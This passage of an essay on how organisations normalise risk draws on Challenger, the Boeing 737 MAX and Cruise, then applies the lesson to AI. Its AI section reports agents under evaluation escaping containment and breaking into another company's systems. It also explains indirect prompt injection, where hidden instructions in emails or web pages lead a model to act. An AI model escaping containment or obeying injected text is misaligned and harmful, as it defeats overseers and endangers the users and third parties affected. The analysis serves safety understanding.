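During the teleconference, Marshall's side compared the flights at 53°F and 75°F. Soot had got past the rings on both, so temperature did not seem to matter. The Commission later drew two charts to show the mistake. One plotted only the flights with damage to the joints between segments, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The other added the flights without damage, nearly all of them in warm weather.

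NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights. The Commission's flight-by-flight list shows damage or signs of heating in these joints on all four flights below 65°F, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven affected would be about 1 in 250. The leak check could also explain part of the pattern, because all four cold flights took place after NASA had raised the test pressure.

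In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis, *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. They fitted a curve relating temperature to the chance of O-ring damage and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated that a catastrophic joint failure had at least a 13 per cent chance at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because that is 22 degrees colder than any flight in the data. That uncertainty was a reason to wait, and essentially the one Thiokol's engineers gave.

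### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

One explanation of such disasters is that managers knowingly break safety rules when they expect to gain more than they lose. Criminologists call such people "amoral calculators". The calculation of a deployment threshold from gains, delays and damages describes an organisation that decides this way. Vaughan rejected this explanation for *Challenger*. In Barkett and colleagues' summary, she argued that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe, because their organisation had for years given them information that supported this belief.

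Much of the testimony fits Vaughan's account. The Commission concluded that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to think the damage critical. L. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver at NASA headquarters, said the boosters had seemed "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program". Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flying the damaged design as long as the temperature stayed within past experience. NASA accepted the damage largely through its own waiver and review procedures, so nobody had to feel they were breaking a rule.

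But there is also evidence of pressure. Two officials told the Commission that headquarters approved the 1983 waiver so that the next shuttle could fly less than a week later, though Weeks denied it. The Commission found that NASA had played down the joint problems in briefings to management. And witnesses who had approved the launch had an obvious reason to say afterwards that they had thought it safe.

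A manager under pressure to launch can sincerely believe that launching is safe. The pressure may make the reassuring reading of ambiguous data more convincing, without the manager ever estimating the danger and deciding to accept it. The testimony includes no example of a manager who thought the risk was high and went ahead anyway. This matters for prevention because heavier penalties have little effect on someone who sees no risk, though they can deter someone who does.

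### How little a clean record proves

The shuttle's 24 successful flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. Suppose that each flight has the same probability, p, of ending in disaster, and that the flights are independent. The chance of n flights without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, statisticians look for the p at which the run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

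(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 24 flights the rule gives 12.5 per cent, close to the exact figure of 11.7 per cent. A shuttle with a more than one in ten chance of crashing on each flight could still have flown 24 times without an accident.

Feynman wrote in an appendix to the Commission's report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79 per cent if the engineers were right and almost 100 per cent if management was right. The successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under management's estimate, although the two estimates differ a thousandfold. It would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss for flight experience alone to support management's estimate. Shuttles eventually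 flew 135 times and two were lost, or about one in 68 flights.

NASA's justification for keeping the joint also cited the record of the Titan III, a rocket whose similar joints had a single O-ring. An engineer at the company that assembled the boosters wrote in 1984 that more than a thousand Titan joints had flown without a failure. Even if the two designs had been identical, that record would, by the rule of three, be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000 for each joint. With six such joints on a shuttle, that is nearly 2 per cent per flight. The engineer himself thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. Boeing later made a similar argument when it cited its military tanker in support of the 737 MAX.

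The same rule explains why driverless cars need such long trials. To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet has to cover 243 million miles without a death, which is three times the distance that people drive for each death. Kalra and Paddock, using a slightly lower death rate, arrived at 275 million miles in 2016. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover those 275 million miles. If its developer changed the software in the meantime, the earlier miles would count only to the extent that the new version behaved like the old one.

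The rule's main weakness is that it is valid only if the next use resembles the previous ones. No shuttle had flown at 31°F, so the 24 flights did not justify even the 12 per cent limit for *Challenger*'s launch. The rule also uses only the final outcome of each flight. Seven flights had returned with damage in the joints between segments, and counting them simply as successes discarded the best available information about how the shuttle might fail.

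### Experiments on near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat narrow escapes as successes. In one experiment, participants read about the manager of an uncrewed space mission and judged how well he had done. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed.

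In another experiment, participants controlling a rover on Mars had to choose whether to wait out bad weather or drive on and risk wrecking the rover. People who knew that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive on than those who didn't. Each safe drive is some evidence that driving is safe, but Dillon and Tinsley found that the near misses made the danger feel smaller even when people's estimate of the odds had not changed.

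In these experiments, the researchers decided who heard about the near misses, so differences between organisations cannot explain the results. But no real rover or crew was at stake, so the experiments cannot show how strong the effect is among people who would have to answer for a disaster.

Evidence from NASA itself is harder to interpret. A later study by Dillon, Tinsley and two colleagues counted the anomalies that staff reported on shuttle missions and found that reports declined before both the *Challenger* disaster and the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. The researchers thought this was probably because staff had come to see some anomalies as normal, not because they had fixed them. *Columbia*'s history supports this reading. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier shuttle missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before a piece of foam fatally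 damaged *Columbia*'s wing.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have since used Vaughan's concept to explain accidents and bad practice in hospitals, refineries, railways and fire services. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) builds a model from 33 papers. In this model, people under pressure take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the new normal, from which they depart again.

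The papers describe some anaesthesia staff disconnecting a patient's monitors before the patient has fully woken, to free the operating room sooner. Train drivers on some routes see warning signals so often that they stop treating them as warnings. Experienced pilots reported getting used to bad weather, and took more risks in it than less experienced pilots did. As Rasmussen expected, new safety equipment can also lead people to skip older precautions.

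Barkett and colleagues overstate the review when they cite it as consistent evidence that the same dynamics operate in every industry examined. The reviewers included only papers that already used the concept or the closely related idea of risk normalisation, so a refinery that took shortcuts for thirty years without an accident, or one that noticed a shortcut and stopped it, would be unlikely to appear. Sedlar and colleagues call their model preliminary and describe the literature as mostly conceptual, which is why they did not use a standard tool to assess its quality. The review shows that people in many industries recognise the pattern, but not how common it is or how much it raises the risk of an accident.

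### From O-rings to AI

Barkett and colleagues argue that four conditions behind earlier disasters are present in AI companies. The first is pressure to release products, which they trace to competition between companies and between the United States and China. They argue that this pressure has already shifted the burden of proof to those who call for caution, as happened at NASA. The second is that when a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster, both the model and the tests seem vindicated, which makes it harder to ask for stricter tests of the next, more capable model. The third is that information gets lost between safety teams, product teams and executives. The fourth is that companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, while outsiders have less and less of the expertise needed to check them.

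A test shows how a model behaves under the conditions of the test, just as 24 flights showed how the O-ring joint behaved at 53°F and above. A more capable model, or an old one with new permissions, may operate outside the conditions tested. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to treat earlier deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and to produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models.

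Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence that AI companies have drifted in this way is weak. They cite safety researchers who resigned and complained that products came first, and OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but not that a run of earlier successes had made OpenAI less careful. They also concede that organisations learning under difficult conditions could see resignations and changes in safety policy too.

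Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether companies are learning or normalising deviance. Companies that are learning would revise their safety policies after new information about risk, and would keep or strengthen their thresholds. Companies that are normalising deviance would loosen their policies over time, particularly after a competitor acts. Anyone could check this by comparing the published versions of the policies, but Barkett and colleagues leave that to future work.

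The concept of normalisation of deviance is also harder to apply to AI than to a rocket. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion against a design that allowed none, whereas AI developers often disagree about whether a model's behaviour is abnormal. Barkett and colleagues think the lack of an agreed standard makes the problem worse, since common practice then becomes the standard. But it also makes their claim harder to test, because deviance can only be measured against a standard.

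In an essay that Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument about language models that read emails or web pages and then act on them. An attacker can hide instructions in such a text, and the model may follow them, which is called indirect prompt injection. Rehberger observes that companies nevertheless let models take consequential actions based on untrusted material. Because this usually goes well, companies become less careful or drop human review, and confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

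A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety from attackers than of safety from mechanical faults. Suppose an email assistant has handled a million messages without an incident. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, but only for messages like those it has received. An attacker can keep trying different wordings until one works and then send it to every user of the assistant. The million harmless messages provide almost no evidence of how the assistant would respond to the attacker's message. Willison doubts that anyone will care about the weakness until it has caused economic harm large enough to make headlines.

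### Hindsight and selection

Everyone who investigated the *Challenger* accident already knew that the shuttle had been destroyed. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged the outcome more predictable than people who didn't know. An inquiry may therefore single out the one warning that proved right among many that did not, and mistake an ordinary argument about a schedule for decisive pressure.

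The objection applies most strongly to witnesses' memories of the teleconference. Boisjoly felt that NASA was pressing for a launch, while Hardy thought the discussion was like many others before a flight. Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Two Marshall managers even disagreed about whether Thiokol, in a preliminary call that afternoon, had recommended a delay or only raised questions that needed an answer.

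The memos of 1978 and 1979, the waivers, Boisjoly's warning of July 1985 and Thiokol's statement that the damage was "not desirable" but acceptable all predate the launch, so hindsight cannot have affected them. They show that people knew about the damage and accepted more of it over time. It is much harder to establish whether the warnings stood out from all the others that NASA's managers received, because the inquiry focused on the problem that had destroyed the shuttle.

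Selection bias is a more serious problem for the general theory. If 90 of 100 organisations had grown used to breaking some safety rule, and accidents struck ten of the 100 at random, investigators would find broken rules in about nine of the ten accidents. They might well blame the rule-breaking, even though it had made no difference. To learn whether rule-breaking matters, they would also have to examine the 90 organisations that had no accident.

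Barkett and colleagues make no claim about how often drift ends in disaster, and they accept that organisations that haven't had an accident rarely open their records to this kind of study. The evidence linking cold to O-ring damage doesn't have this weakness, because it includes flights that came back undamaged, but no comparable data exist for the organisational part of the theory. Like Rasmussen's model, that part still needs a study that follows many organisations from before any accident.

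## How a risk assessment gives way

An organisation can complete every step of a risk assessment and still deploy a dangerous system. Kroll and colleagues describe people who carry out risk management tasks for their own sake, whether or not the tasks reduce risk. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organisation can comply fully with its safety procedures and still cause a catastrophe. An assessment can fail to constrain a decision in at least six ways, some much easier to detect from the paperwork than others.

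| What happens | What a reader of the file sees |
|---|---|
| Someone fixes a convenient assumption early | A premise that every later document repeats, with little testing behind it |
| The assessor puts the hazard in too low a class | A sound analysis for that class, and a brief reason for choosing it |
| Someone narrows the scope | Thorough answers to the questions asked, and silence on the rest |
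| The assessor depends on the assessed | A valid signature, with the dependence visible only in contracts and organisation charts |
| Someone withholds information | Nothing odd, unless another file holds the missing facts |
| An official grants a waiver | The rule, the exception and usually a name and a reason |

An early assumption is especially hard to catch if nobody thinks of it as a claim about risk. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a model that selected high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers measured how ill patients were by the cost of their healthcare. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it.

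A hazard's class determines how much protection a system needs. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, a "major" failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one must be rarer than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, one sensor is enough for a system whose failure is major. If the failure is catastrophic, the designer needs a second sensor to compare with the first. Two independent sensors would both give false readings in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. An engineer who classes a catastrophic failure as "major" therefore permits it 10,000 times as often, even if every later calculation is correct.

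### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so the case is evidence about how organisations assess automation, not about how AI behaves.

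The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation that drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it "partisan". Its claims about Boeing's motives therefore call for caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and minutes.

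Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2011 it agreed to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required such training. Southwest later ordered 200 aircraft, with an option on 191 more, so a requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The programme's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that avoiding the requirement was "a design objective". In July 2014, two years before the FAA ruled on this, Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course.

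The aim influenced the design as well as the marketing. An engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading that pilots could compare with the measured one. Managers rejected the proposal in 2013, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The same year, employees worried that if they stressed that MCAS was new, there might be "a greater certification and training impact", so they agreed to call it an addition to the existing speed trim system when talking to outsiders.

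This description was technically accurate, and Boeing later pointed out that it had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and told them it was new. The committee accepted that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, but criticised how the company had presented it. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on features of the aircraft, but none was specifically about MCAS. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the system. The panel thought the paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved, could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose.

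### A stronger MCAS and a slow pilot

MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in conditions that airliners rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Teal and the programme's general manager approved the change on 30 March. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

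Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures for the more powerful version, so the completed analysis on file covered a weaker system than the one that flew. Boeing maintained that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in test flights. The international panel nevertheless found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some safety documents to describe the new version.

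The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, alternating between flights. A Boeing employee asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. When someone asked in June 2016 what would happen if the reading was faulty, a colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", which was wrong. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker, whose record the company cited to regulators, had a much safer version that used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, with less force. Pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the control column.

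Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, as severe enough to require a backup sensor. That rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond, which federal guidance assumed would be within four seconds. But in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, which also gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House committee that investigated found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, airlines or pilots about the test result, and no rule required it to.

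In Boeing's defence, one slow reaction does not show how often pilots are slow, but even rare slow reactions can be a serious problem. Suppose the sensor in our example gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours and one crew in 100 responds too late. The aircraft would then crash about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

Airline pilots also had a harder task than the assessment assumed. A faulty sensor set off other warnings at the same time, and Boeing acknowledged in December 2018 that it had not tested this combination in a simulator before certification. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had counted on them to correct a malfunction, but leaving MCAS out of the manual made a quick correction less likely.

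Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign he didn't know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it's true, he approved a dangerous system without weighing the danger.

### Boeing staff as the FAA's assessors

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, check on its behalf whether an aircraft meets the rules. This spares the agency from duplicating the manufacturer's technical staff. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. According to the committee, the FAA at first kept the authority to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it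 rejected a draft of the second because of errors, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The MAX received its certificate in March.

Authorised representatives are supposed to act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. These figures don't show that pressure changed any particular finding. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond, and frightened people less likely, so the true percentages could be lower or higher.

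Specific cases are stronger evidence. One representative approved the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim. At least four knew about the ten-second reaction, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Another knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet and agreed to postpone the repair for three years.

The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke the rules. The FAA's draft review after the first crash found gaps in the information it had received, but no "noncompliances". The FAA had also openly exempted the MAX from needing a modern alerting system that ranks warnings by urgency, because it accepted Boeing's argument that installing one would be impractical and expensive. Such a system might have reduced the confusion in both cockpits.

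In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with over 2,900 deaths. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding the aircraft. Waiting may have seemed tolerable because the estimate covered the whole life of the fleet. Fifteen crashes over 30 years, for example, would average one every two years, and Boeing might have fixed the software before the next one. The second crash happened three months after the estimate.

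### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, the driverless-taxi subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was expanding quickly in 2023. GM had told investors to expect steep revenue growth, and in August California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car then pulled forward to get out of the way, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

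The next day, Cruise's staff met officials from agencies including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging and that the department had learned of it from another agency. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what the company had told regulators. Cruise filed the resulting report with the Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

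More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings, including some who briefed officials. Quinn Emanuel concluded that those briefing officials had meant to disclose it by playing a 45-second video and letting the "video speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident.

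Cruise's disclosures varied by audience. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours. San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments saw it without interruption and, according to Cruise employees, discussed the dragging in full. The employees also said that the Public Utilities Commission had declined an offer to see it. Journalists saw only a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. Some agencies therefore had a record of the dragging while others were judging the car's safety without it.

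The press drew different lessons from the findings. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) led with the finding that Cruise had not meant to deceive, while Rogerson (2024), in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, emphasised failed leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality. By then, Smart Cities Dive reported, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened their own investigations. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation of the crash. After that admission, it is hard to read the law firm's conclusion about the meetings as clearing the company.

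Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But it did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings comes mainly from Cruise's side. It could not determine forensically which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024) observes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that both Cruise and its parent company, GM, were the firm's clients, and that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. The report therefore does not show whether GM's plans for growth affected what Cruise told officials. The firm's work still had value even though it was paid by those it assessed, since it published findings that embarrassed its client, but the report's scope shielded some of the people who might have applied pressure.

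The review also excluded the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes, which the firm left to engineers. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, examined both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), using the published investigation material. In his reading, the misleading briefings were only part of the failure. The car did not accurately locate the pedestrian after the collision, and its automatic response then made her situation worse. Driverless cars commonly respond to trouble by moving to a place or state their designers consider least risky, such as the side of the road. Koopman argues that this strategy is inadequate in complicated situations. Pulling over usually protects people from other traffic, but it is dangerous if someone is under the car. Better disclosure would have informed the regulators sooner, but it would not have corrected the software's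 assumption that pulling over was the safest response.

### Waivers in US civilian government

Waivers are the easiest of the six failures to see, if someone publishes them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how US federal agencies are managed, set rules for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train its operators. They also have to provide human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

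An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, in coordination with other officials. The officer has to explain in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, why the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency then has to report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary with the reasons, which NASA did not do with its waivers for the shuttle's booster joints.

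The first ground for a waiver is stronger than the second. It can serve safety, for example if months of further testing would delay a flood-warning system that is already better than the one in use. The second lets an official set aside a safeguard because it gets in the way of the agency's work, and an agency under pressure is likely to see many safeguards that way. Chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting the use of AI in their agencies, so the person who decides on a waiver has a reason to grant it that an independent safety authority would not have.

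An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding, with written reasons, that a system does not meet the definition of high-impact, even if its use is on the memorandum's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Suppose a system flags benefit claims as fraudulent and a clerk approves each refusal. The agency might argue that the clerk makes the decision and that the system's output is not the principal basis for that decision. But if the clerk accepts nearly every flag, the system is deciding who loses their benefits without the required safeguards. An agency that reports no waivers may have followed every required practice, or it may have put its riskiest systems in a lower class. To tell which, a reader would need the agency's reasons for each classification and figures on how often staff overrule the system.

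The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the Pentagon has a Barrier Removal Board to waive internal requirements that slow its AI projects.

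## How eager adopters select themselves and misjudge the risk

Even if every organisation assesses a new system honestly and under no pressure, the first to adopt it will tend to be those that overrate it. Suppose the supplier of the sedative-dosing system approaches 100 hospitals. None of them knows exactly how much good or harm the system would do, so some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. Only the hospitals with high estimates buy it. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

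### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done the same, but there were still virtually no wild rabbits there. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate that when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for them all. A hospital would have this problem if any of its five departments could connect an outside AI agent to the shared patient records, because one bad connection would expose them all.

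In the model, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Each of N parties estimates V with some random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. If p is the chance that one party wrongly acts on a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A party acts wrongly only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. It holds back the other 84 per cent of the time. All five of five parties hold back only 42 per cent of the time (0.84⁵), so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one acts. The same calculation for other cases gives these chances that somebody takes a harmful step:

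| True value of the step | One party | Five parties | Ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 11% | 21% |

The most optimistic party decides what happens, and the larger the group, the more that party is likely to overestimate the benefit, even though no party becomes more careless as the group grows. The highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the true value, which is enough to make a step worth −1 look slightly beneficial.

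These figures rest on the assumptions that every party wants what is best for all, that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and that the parties' errors are unrelated. In practice, parties often share errors. If all five relied on the same flawed trial and made exactly the same error, the chance that at least one would act would fall back to 16 per cent, the same as for one party alone. But a shared error that always raises estimates makes things worse. If a supplier's sales material raised every estimate by 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five would act would rise from 58 to 84 per cent.

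Consultation helps a great deal if the parties' errors are unrelated. The chance of a mistake falls to about 1 per cent when the five parties average their estimates before anyone acts, and to 3 per cent when they hold a binding majority vote. Voting is less effective when misleading sales material raises everyone's estimates. If it adds 0.5 to each one, a majority would still approve the harmful step 17 per cent of the time.

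Parties that can't consult each other can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by acting only when they expect a larger benefit. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, two parties should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four parties only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accordingly argues that the curse is not a flaw inherent in all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational parties could avoid it without communicating, but doubt that real people can usually do the calculation.

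Requiring more approvals also makes it more likely that a beneficial system will be blocked. If five officials can each veto a system whose true value is +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of them will wrongly block it.

A hospital that buys a dosing system puts only its own patients at risk, so one eager hospital does not decide for the rest. But the buyers will still be a biased group. If the system's true value is −1 at every hospital, about 16 of the 100 will buy it, expecting an average benefit of about 0.5. If the true value is +1, about 84 will rightly buy it, but they will overrate it by about 0.3 on average. The enthusiasm of existing customers is therefore weak evidence that a system works.

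### Results from volunteer sites

Some early adopters are right about their own case and may volunteer because a system suits them unusually well, but it would be a mistake to expect the same results elsewhere. Economists call this site selection bias. It is difficult to measure because few programmes have gone through proper trials at enough sites, but *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers one that has.

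The company Opower sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013, fifty-eight American utilities had started 111 randomised trials of the letters, covering 8.6 million households. Each trial had a control group that received no letters, so its result was reliable for the households in it. In the first ten trials the letters reduced electricity use by about 1.7 per cent in the first year, but in the next 101 the average was 1.26 per cent. Projecting the early results onto the later sites would have overstated the savings by about a third.

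Allcott had detailed data on more than 500,000 households in the first ten trials, and tried two methods of correcting for differences such as electric heating and house size. Both still overstated the later savings, one by 0.41 percentage points and the other by 0.66.

The early sites differed in ways that household data did not capture. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas joined sooner, and their customers responded more strongly. Many utilities also began with heavy users, who could save more, and added other households later. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and then got weaker results. But all the measured differences between utilities explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites.

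In medicine, this bias can lead to deaths. In the 1990s two large trials tested surgery for a hardened artery in the neck, and admitted only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates. The trials found the surgery relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. But Allcott cites later research showing that death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

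A hospital that volunteers to pilot an AI system is likely to have good data, capable technical staff and a senior doctor who wants the pilot to succeed. The head of intensive care in the hypothetical hospital admired the dosing system after seeing it at work in another hospital that had chosen to buy it. But his own ward might have had more patients with kidney failure or fewer nurses to notice a wrong dose.

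Allcott's study is good evidence that this kind of bias can persist through ten careful trials, but the bias may be much larger or smaller for AI. Opower's letters were much the same everywhere, whereas an AI system's performance can depend heavily on local records and staff. The bias could also go the other way because, as Allcott points out, innovative organisations may already have effective programmes that leave less for a new one to improve. He also measured an average saving, while in a risky role the main concern may be a rare failure that no pilot is large enough to reveal.

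Allcott's best remedy is to choose test sites at random from all the places where a programme might eventually run. In his data, even a fairly small random sample predicted the overall result better than the early volunteers did. If random choice is impossible, researchers can try especially hard to recruit reluctant sites. For the dosing system, that would mean persuading some hospitals to join a trial after they had declined the system.

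### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

The people keenest to rely on AI may not be those who understand it best. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how knowledge of AI relates to reliance on it among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a military aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft from partly or fully obscured images, with 7 or 10 seconds for each.

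In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training. They also randomly varied whether the suggestion was right. To measure each participant's background in AI, they combined a short quiz with questions about familiarity with AI and experience using it.

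Participants with the least background changed their answer after the AI's suggestion about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

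Because the AI was sometimes right, whether people changed their answers at the right times is a better sign of good judgement than whether they changed them at all. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the accuracy of these decisions rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. But the researchers did not assign people their background, so something else about the better-informed participants could explain the difference. There were also few real experts, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions completely correctly.

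When the adviser was still being tested, participants followed an AI more often than a human analyst, but they preferred the human when both had been extensively tested. People may therefore trust an AI that is still being tested more than a person who is still in training. A description of extensive testing mainly influenced people who already trusted AI, so a supplier's assurances may work best on the customers least inclined to check them.

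The experiment measured whether members of the public followed advice about pictures, with no lives at stake. It did not test who would choose to buy an autonomous system or put it in charge of something dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior military staff who would identify such images, but they also recommend studying people who work in national security.

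### Arizona's invitation to driverless cars

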